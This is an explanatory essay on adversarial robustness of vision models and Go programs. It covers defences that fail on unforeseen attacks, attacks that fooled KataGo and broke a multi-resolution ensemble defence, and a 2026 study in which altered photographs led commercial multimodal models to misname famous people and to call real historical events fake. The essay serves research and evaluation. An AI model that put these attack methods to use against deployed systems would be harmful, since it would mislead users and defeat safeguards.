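### Attacks that the defender did not plan for

A model that copes with random snow can still fail on snow that an attacker designs. Kang and colleagues wrote a program that adjusts the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes so that a classifier makes mistakes. Light snow designed this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

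They adversarially trained 48 networks and measured how well each withstood attacks that it had not trained on. For each attack, the score is

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as networks trained for that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks: fog, snow, warping, striped texture, changes to the compressed image file, and pixel changes whose total size is limited.

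| Changes used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score when the largest change is limited | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Largest change up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Largest change up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Largest change up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean distance limited | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

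Kang and colleagues' figures suggest that robustness partly carries over to unforeseen attacks, although they conclude that current defences provide little. Training on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel tripled the average score against these attacks, and training on changes limited by Euclidean distance raised it to about half of what specialised training achieves. The improvement extended to snow and warping, which look nothing like small pixel changes, but not to fog.

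Testing only the attack used in training can hide a loss of robustness to other attacks. Raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the score on the training attack from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on the others from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on two norms at once took twice the computing power and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Extra data also helped much less here than with random corruption. A network trained on about a billion images averaged 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a smaller network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training.

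### Small design choices matter

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that how much robustness carries over depends partly on how a network first processes the picture. They trained networks on changes of up to 4/255 per value, then attacked them with changes limited by Euclidean distance or by the sum of their absolute values. Some networks first cut the picture into separate 4 by 4 squares, while others used small overlapping filters, which added very little to the network's size.

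| First step | Training | Unaltered pictures | Largest change limited (trained) | Euclidean distance limited | Sum of changes limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate squares | basic | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| Overlapping filters | basic | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Separate squares | longer and more varied | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Overlapping filters | longer and more varied | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

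With basic training, the two designs are almost equally robust to the attack they trained on, but the one with overlapping filters gets twice as many pictures right under an attack that limits the sum of the changes. Engineers can therefore help robustness carry over without knowing the attack in advance. However, all three attacks limit the size of the change by a norm, so these results cover only similar attacks. Even the best network withstood only half as many attacks of the last type as of the type it trained on.

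### Training on everything that looks the same

Another option is to train on a much larger family. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to include every change that people can't see. They measured how similar two pictures look by running both through a network and taking the distance between the two sets of layer outputs. In an online study, this measure agreed well with people's judgements on seven kinds of alteration. During adversarial training, they then searched for the worst picture within a fixed perceptual distance of the original.

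On 100 ImageNet classes, the network given perceptual training classified 32.5% of pictures correctly against five attacks, counting a picture only if the network withstood all five. The attacks included warping and recolouring, and the perceptual training used none of them. Training with changes limited by Euclidean distance gave 12.3%, and limiting the largest change to any pixel gave 0.5%.

The perceptual family already contains much of what the five attacks can do, so this result is better evidence that a well-chosen larger family is worth training on than that robustness carries over to other kinds of input. Training is also far from covering that family. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy with changes that people still couldn't see. Graffiti is mostly outside the family because people can see it, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge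 the same about stickers.

### When robustness has to carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proved a condition under which robustness must carry over. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that contains it. They divide the network into an extractor, h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final part that turns the features into class scores. The variation V(h, T) is how far apart the features of two altered versions of the same picture can be when both versions come from T, averaged over pictures. The bound is

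(worst-case loss on T) − (worst-case loss on S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the scores can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change.

The proof uses the fact that both sets contain the original picture. Moving from that picture to the worst one in T changes the features by at most the variation, and so raises the loss by at most ρ · σ times the variation. Suppose ρ is 1.4, σ is 1 and the variation is 0.5 for every picture. The loss can then rise by at most 0.7, which would lower confidence in the right class from 90% to about 45%.

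The engineer doesn't know T and can't measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an "expansion function", a rule that turns the variation over S into an upper limit on the variation over T. They prove that one exists when the extractor is linear and the sets are made of norm balls.

A feature that is a weighted sum of colour values shows how robustness to small changes could carry over to stickers. If each value can change by up to 8/255 in either direction, it has a range of 16/255, unless it is close to pure black or white. A sticker can set the values it covers to anything from 0 to 1, a range about 16 times as wide. It can therefore move the feature at most 16 times as far as the small changes can, so reducing the effect of small changes also limits the effect of a sticker.

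Nobody has proved a similar limit for deep networks in general. Dai and colleagues looked for one in 315 saved versions of small networks for each training attack and found that a straight line bounded the variation, but they tested only norm balls. The sticker experiments by Wu and colleagues are less encouraging, because networks trained on norm balls often misread the stop signs.

One way to apply the bound is to add a penalty for variation over S to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 in training, the penalty raised accuracy against a combination of larger pixel changes, warping and recolouring from 2.5% to 12.6%. Accuracy on the training attack changed little, from 47.5% to 48.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Adding the penalty to the stronger version of perceptual training raised combined accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%.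 The theory explains why some robustness carries over, but Dai and colleagues admit that the bound can be too loose to predict how much.

### Go programs and the same mistake in new shapes

Go is a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how to beat it by getting it to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help.

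Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this weakness by training new attackers:

- **Known positions.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. A retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developer then added positions from that attacker too, but another one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.
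- **Repeated rounds.** The team alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program rarely lost to attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps.
- **A different network.** The team replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

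Most of the new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes. People find the differences subtle and can defend against all of the rings in the same way, but the program seems to have learned to defend against only the particular rings in its training. The digit networks of Nguyen and colleagues failed similarly.

This is strong evidence because Go should be an easy case. The rules are exact, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and the program already plays better than people on average. But the defences did make attacks harder, and nine rounds produced only a few attackers to learn from. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that finding many more attacks, with less computing power for each, might eventually cover the family.

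### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that didn't depend on examples of attacks. Fort has argued that attacks on vision are a small version of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In both cases, people are trying to give a machine something they can use but can't write down, either their eyesight or their values. The machine's outputs match people's judgments in almost every ordinary case, but there are so many possible inputs that mismatches can be too rare to find by chance and still easy to find by searching. Fort sees adversarial training as patching these mismatches one by one, and he wants models whose vision is more like people's.

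The analogy describes the search problem well, though checking a picture's label is much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

The defence, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combines three ideas:

1. The network receives several copies of the picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small shifts. This loosely imitates the movements of the eye.
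2. Its middle layers make predictions too. An attack that makes the final layer see a car in a picture of a dog often leaves the middle layers seeing a dog.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by using, for example, the third-highest adjusted score for each class, so that one very confident layer can't decide the answer.

Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, both above the previous records. When the team altered pictures to raise the network's score for a class, the changes also looked like that class to people, which suggested that the network relied on the same features as human vision.

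In November 2024, a team including Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced accuracy almost to zero. Fort found a bug, which the team confirmed. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so a pixel value could change by as much as 160/255.

The corrected attack still broke most of the defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy with the published code, and it classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack. They found that CrossMax was masking the gradients. They then altered pictures to fool a version that averaged the predictions instead of using CrossMax, and the real model classified only 32.6% of those pictures correctly. Averaging the gradient over many random versions of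 the input, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered accuracy to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. They used only 100 test pictures, but drops this large can't be due to chance.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model, though that too is only an upper limit. Fort adds that some successful attacks also changed what people saw. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes, most labelled an altered house "road", as the model had. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes of this kind in some of their altered pictures but not in others.

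An accuracy of 11% is far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training in 2017. The version with added adversarial training was never released, so its figures are unconfirmed. Fort may still be right that models need to see more like people do, but changes that make sense to people turned out to be poor evidence of robustness.

### Current multimodal models

Multimodal models, such as recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, accept both pictures and text and were trained on far more varied images than the networks above. If varied training images were enough to produce general robustness, these models should have it.

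Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that by 2024 large vision models had come to agree fairly well with people on noisy and unusual pictures. But they also note that models that do well on such pictures remain extremely fragile under targeted attacks.

Commercial products also have that fragility. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial models that were current in May 2026 without access to their code or weights. They altered each picture until several public CLIP models represented it much like a different target, then showed it to the commercial models. In most tests, they changed no colour value by more than 8/255.

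One experiment used 90 altered photographs of ten famous people. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, failed to name the right person in 84 to 96% of cases and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22 to 54%. The experiment excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people. A second experiment used eight photographs of historical events, altered to resemble the phrase "fake news". Claude Opus 4.6 judged the event fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

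The method is about ten years old, and the attackers did not adapt it to each model, so a better attack would probably succeed more often. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, presumably because the models read the words. For photographs of medicine boxes, the team had to raise the limit to 32/255. The word on a stop sign might also make it harder to attack, although paint could cover the word.

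*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine more than one vision component and found that the weakest component limited the robustness of the whole model.

These results cover deliberate attacks only and give no error rate for ordinary grain, fog or blur.

### A test with secret alterations

In most of these experiments, the defenders could know the attacks in advance. ImageNet-C and the bird-or-bicycle warm-up are public, and Kang and colleagues can only ask developers not to train on their six attacks. Even a developer who never trains on a public attack may try twenty designs and keep the one that does best against it.

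A better test would keep the kinds of alteration secret until the model is final. It could work like this:

1. An independent group prepares many kinds of alteration, such as ivy, dried mud, torn posters and several styles of graffiti, and checks that people can still recognise the objects.
2. Developers submit finished models and list every kind of alteration they used in training or testing.
3. The group reveals the alterations and measures accuracy twice for each kind, on random examples and on the worst examples that skilled attackers can find with full access to the model.
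4. The group trains a specialised network on each kind and compares the results, so that a difficult alteration doesn't look like a failure to carry over.

When testing whether robustness carries over, the number of kinds of input matters more than the number of pictures. A model could be counted as passing on a kind if it keeps at least 80% of the specialised network's accuracy. If it passes on all 20 kinds drawn at random from a large pool, we can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 86% of the pool. Raising the 86% to 95%, at the same confidence, would require it to pass on all of 59 randomly drawn kinds. Neither result would cover kinds outside the pool, which an attacker could invent.

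The group could also include alterations that differ from the training list by varying amounts, from a new colour of sticker to a new type of damage. If performance fell only slowly as the differences grew, engineers could list a few examples of graffiti and trust the model with the rest. If a new sticker shape were enough to cause failures, as new ring shapes were in Go, they would have to train on each kind separately. The group could use each set of alterations for only one test, because developers would start training on the set as soon as the group revealed it.

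## Who decides the right answer for an unusual input?

The organisers of a secret test would have to check that people still recognise each altered object. Adversarial training and verification skip that check. A search may alter millions of pictures during training, and a proof may cover more pictures than anyone could ever look at, so both methods usually assume that an altered picture keeps the label of its original. If O(x) is the right answer for a picture x and S is the set of permitted changes, the assumption is

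O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ in S

Few people would dispute that a photograph with faint grain should keep its original label. That assumption has to fail at some point for graffiti, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can fix it.

### From a small tag to a different sign

Suppose a vandal returns to the same stop sign every night and adds more paint.

| State of the sign | Label if the assumption holds | What a driver would probably say |
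|---|---|---|
| A small tag in one corner | Stop | Stop |
| Half the face covered, "ST" still showing | Stop | Stop |
| The whole face grey, only the octagon visible | Stop | Stop, or "can't tell" |
| The face repainted as a 45 mph speed limit | Stop | Speed limit 45 |

The last column is a guess. American rules reserve the octagon for stop signs, so the bare outline is still a clue for drivers, but some people would surely hesitate.

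The assumption is false by the last row. If the vandal also hides the corners behind a white rectangular board, the camera receives the same picture as it would from a genuine speed limit sign. A model that still answers "stop" must also answer "stop" for the genuine sign. Robustness across the whole sequence would therefore make the model wrong in the last row.

The junction still requires a stop, since a vandal can't change the law, and a good map might give the car that information. But nothing in the picture shows it, so a classifier can't learn it from any amount of training on pictures.

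The assumption leads to contradictions well before the last row. If signs A and B have the same outline and an attacker can cover up to half of either one with anything, painting the right half of sign B over the right half of sign A gives the same picture as painting the left half of sign A over the left half of sign B. The assumption gives this picture two different labels, so no classifier can be right about both. More generally, two signs that differ on a share d of their faces can be altered into the same picture once the attacker can cover a share d/2 of either face.

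A German 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in the few strokes that close the 3. The specification for stop signs allowed 10% of the face to be covered, which is more than enough to turn one speed limit into the other. That specification avoided the problem by also requiring that people can still read the word, so people still decide the right answer.

### Digits that people see and networks miss

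An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not people's answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines the reverse, where a change to the input alters people's answers but not the model's.

The researchers worked with handwritten digits. For each one, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that image as a guide for changing the original within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

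The table gives the program's results. For the pictures on which people's most common answer had changed, the last two columns show how often each network gave the new answer. The trained network was built with Mądry and colleagues' method to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so only the middle row tests it within that limit.

| Permitted change | Successful alterations | Undefended network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
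|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The networks' percentages are based on at most a few dozen pictures per row, but the difference is in the same direction in all three rows, and the other robust networks in the study also did worse than the undefended one. The larger the changes a network was trained to withstand, the less often it agreed with people. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

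Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with certificates for 87% of the test digits at a limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is correct, but the network keeps its answer even after the digit has become a different one.

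A network can be this stable because the handwritten digits in this collection are almost entirely black and white. A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so a network that treats everything above 0.5 as white can recover the original almost perfectly. People don't apply such a threshold, so if someone fills the gaps in a 3 with grey at 0.4 and dims its strokes to 0.6, most viewers will see an 8 on a black background.

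The network can do well on ordinary tests this way because the collection is tidy. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is counting the pixels brighter than one half. The count presumably has little to do with whether a figure is an 8, but in this collection it predicts 8s fairly well, and it still does so after changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

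A change of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual limit for photographs, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. The team chose digits because they were the only images on which researchers had made networks robust to large changes. Photographs have the same problem in principle. In one of the team's examples, a Euclidean distance of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same total size is imperceptible. A model whose answer stays the same under every change of that size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. The problem is smaller at 8/255 but still present, since Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid pictures at that size on CIFAR-10.

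A perfect measure of distance would put any two pictures of the same thing closer together than any two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the pictures. With it, an engineer would need only one labelled picture per class, and could classify every new picture without error by finding the nearest labelled one. So nobody can define a perfect perturbation set first and train the perfect classifier afterwards. Imperfect measures can still help, as Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual distance did.

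### Asking people

An alternative is to show the altered pictures to people and use their answers as labels, but this would be slow during training. Suppose a network makes 100 passes over 50,000 pictures and the search alters every picture on each pass. If three judges each spend three seconds on every one of the 5 million altered pictures, they need 12,500 hours in total, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The search would produce different pictures for a different network, so the judges would have to start again.

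Small changes to a picture can also influence people's answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made small changes that fooled many vision models at once and adjusted the models to imitate the first stages of human sight. The changes influenced the choices of people who saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second. The experiment therefore tested first impressions and provides little evidence about a judge who can study a picture.

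A later experiment found a much stronger effect with longer viewing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to find small changes to a photograph that made the networks assign it to another class. These changes also "strongly and precisely" altered the class people reported. Changes designed on ordinary networks did not have this effect.

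*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the networks had trained against changes with a Euclidean length of 1, 3 or 10, while the changes shown to people went up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each picture for up to 0.8 seconds, and random changes of length 30 had no effect on their judgements. Davis adds that readers can see the effect of the deliberate changes in the published pictures, so it isn't due entirely to the short viewing time.

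A change of 30, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is about two and a half times the usual limit of 8. The result shows that human judgement, like a network's output, can change at distances where random testing finds nothing, but it doesn't show that people fail inside the standard norm ball. Gaziv and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision and may miss other changes that would work. They leave open whether every picture has such a change nearby, and whether it could lead to any class.

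Whether these people made a mistake depends on what "right" means. If the right answer is whatever people see, then a good classifier should label a picture of a dog "cat" when viewers now see a cat. If it is whatever stood in front of the camera, the viewers are wrong. A service that removes violent images can reasonably use the first meaning, since it exists to protect viewers. A car needs the second, because it can hit an obstacle that nobody recognises.

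The practical damage to human labelling looks limited, because judges who have plenty of time and don't all see the same altered version would be hard to steer without anyone noticing. But their answers need the same scrutiny as a model's, especially when the altered pictures come from a search through a robust network, as they do in adversarial training.

### The dispute over "Ironing Out the Squiggles"

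Davis finds the same experiment encouraging for adversarial training. The "squiggles" are the places where a model's border between classes differs from the one people would draw. If attacks on a robust network change what people see, the two borders must be close together there. He sees the same pattern in Mądry and colleagues' digits, where attacks on the robust network remove part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7 instead of adding meaningless specks.

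Davis's essay discusses a 2018 exchange between two writers on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to leave squiggles that a powerful search could find and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Davis thinks the human experiments favour Christiano, though he says he isn't an expert and doesn't claim that the problem is solved. Later curves from Bartoldson and colleagues partly support both sides, because accuracy keeps rising with scale but matching people that way would take an impractical amount of computing power.

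One commenter under the essay objects that adversarial training treats symptoms, because it teaches a network to give less weight to certain features, such as fine texture, without teaching it what people mean by a class. Another reader replies that very large networks have largely lost the preference for texture. In a test cited in the thread, the images combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People follow the shape 96% of the time, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters does so 87% of the time. The first commenter answers that researchers may have trained for that test, and that other differences could remain.

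The complaint applies to the digit networks of Tramèr and colleagues, which became robust by relying on something people don't use. It applies less well to the networks of Gaziv and colleagues. These were trained against changes of at most 10, yet attacks of up to 30 still changed images in ways that made sense to people. Photographs may be too varied for a simple trick like the 0.5 threshold to work, but nobody has shown that variety rules out every such trick.

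The same commenter's other point, that strange inputs come without correct labels, is harder to answer. An altered picture can often keep the original's label if the two are close enough. This doesn't work for the AI systems Davis is ultimately interested in, which search for actions a learned judge will approve of, because a plan that differs slightly from a good one may be terrible. Asking people about every strange plan would be slow, and the commenter cites the human experiments as a reason to distrust their answers.

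A separate objection in the thread is that many real categories may have no smooth border, in which case no robust classifier could exist for them. For example, small differences between business plans can decide whether they turn a profit, so profitable and unprofitable plans may be finely mixed. The reply is that a model can learn a border that isn't smooth. Some function maps plans to profits, and if standard methods approximate it badly in odd places, that is a weakness of the methods.

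The objector then compares the border to a fractal, a shape that stays jagged however closely one looks. Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly refining a guess, produces such borders. For an equation with three solutions, such as z³ = 1, the starting points that lead to each solution form a region, and every point on a border touches all three regions. The objector accepts that most starting points are far from any border, but an attacker can choose a point close to one.

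I think the reply is right that a jagged border can be learned from enough examples, but the objection is right about robustness. Where a tiny change flips the true answer, a model that keeps its answer is wrong, so the label-keeping assumption fails there for any model. For road signs, how much this matters depends on how many realistic pictures lie close to a border. The number is probably small for stop signs, because the word, the colour and the shape must all be gone before people change their answer. It is larger for speed limits, since only a few strokes separate one limit from another.

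People's own categories may also have smooth but blurry boundaries. Psychologists have found that adults treat membership in animal categories as all or nothing, but membership in artefact categories as a matter of degree. Signs are artefacts, so there may be no single right label for one half covered in paint.

### Three answers for static

Static has no labeled original, so someone has to choose which answer counts as correct, and that choice changes how hard the problem is.

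If no label is right, the model should keep all its confidences low, which is the goal Bitterwolf and colleagues chose. Engineers then only need to know that a picture of static shows none of the classes.

If "none of these" is the right answer for static, then static can be labeled like any other picture, and both adversarial training and ordinary certificates apply. But the new class needs a boundary with every other class, so images partway between a photograph and static raise the same labeling problem as the graffiti sequence.

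The remaining option is to accept any answer. Tramèr and colleagues put unrecognisable inputs in a "garbage class", and their definition of a robust classifier allows any answer on them. The bird-or-bicycle contest did much the same by counting an image only if the judges agreed unanimously on its label. This makes the family of meaningless inputs trivial to cover, because no answer counts as wrong.

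The harm depends on what the system does with the answer. A program that sorts holiday photographs does little harm if it labels static as a beach. But a phone that unlocks for a face must not unlock for static, and a car that detects a stop sign in sensor noise may brake on a motorway. Accepting any answer is the wrong standard for these two uses. A "none of these" class suits the phone well, since a refusal delays the owner by only a few seconds. For the car, low confidence may be more useful, because it lets the system combine a doubtful frame with the next one.

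### Measuring where people change their minds

Much of this disagreement is about facts that an experiment could establish. Researchers could photograph 200 signs of different kinds, adding paint in ten stages from a small tag to a completely different sign. For each picture, 50 people would choose from a list of signs or answer "can't tell". That is 100,000 answers, or about 83 hours of work at three seconds each. No one should see two stages of the same sign, because the earlier stage would reveal the answer.

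The results would give each picture a label with a known level of support. If at least 95% of people still see a stop sign, the model must output "stop". If fewer than 95% agree on any sign, it may abstain. Once 95% agree on a new sign, the model must change its answer, and a certificate that still guarantees "stop" beyond that point counts against the model. With 50 judges, a measured agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so pictures near the cut-off would need more judges.

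If agreement stayed high and then collapsed at about the same coverage for most signs, engineers could set one limit and safely assume that graffiti below it leaves the correct label unchanged. If the limit differed between signs, they would have more work but could use the same method. The experiment could also include paint designed with a robust network, in the manner of Gaziv and colleagues. If this paint changed people's answers at a far lower coverage than ordinary graffiti does, the painted area would be a poor way to define the family.

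The same approach could test whether borders are jagged. The commenter who doubted smooth borders proposed giving an image generator blends of three prompts, "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain", with the same starting noise each time, then classifying the images and plotting the results. If people classified the images instead, the plot would show whether their answers change once or flip back and forth as the blend shifts from one prompt to another. Fading photographs of cats into static would show where people stop seeing a cat and how much that point varies between them.
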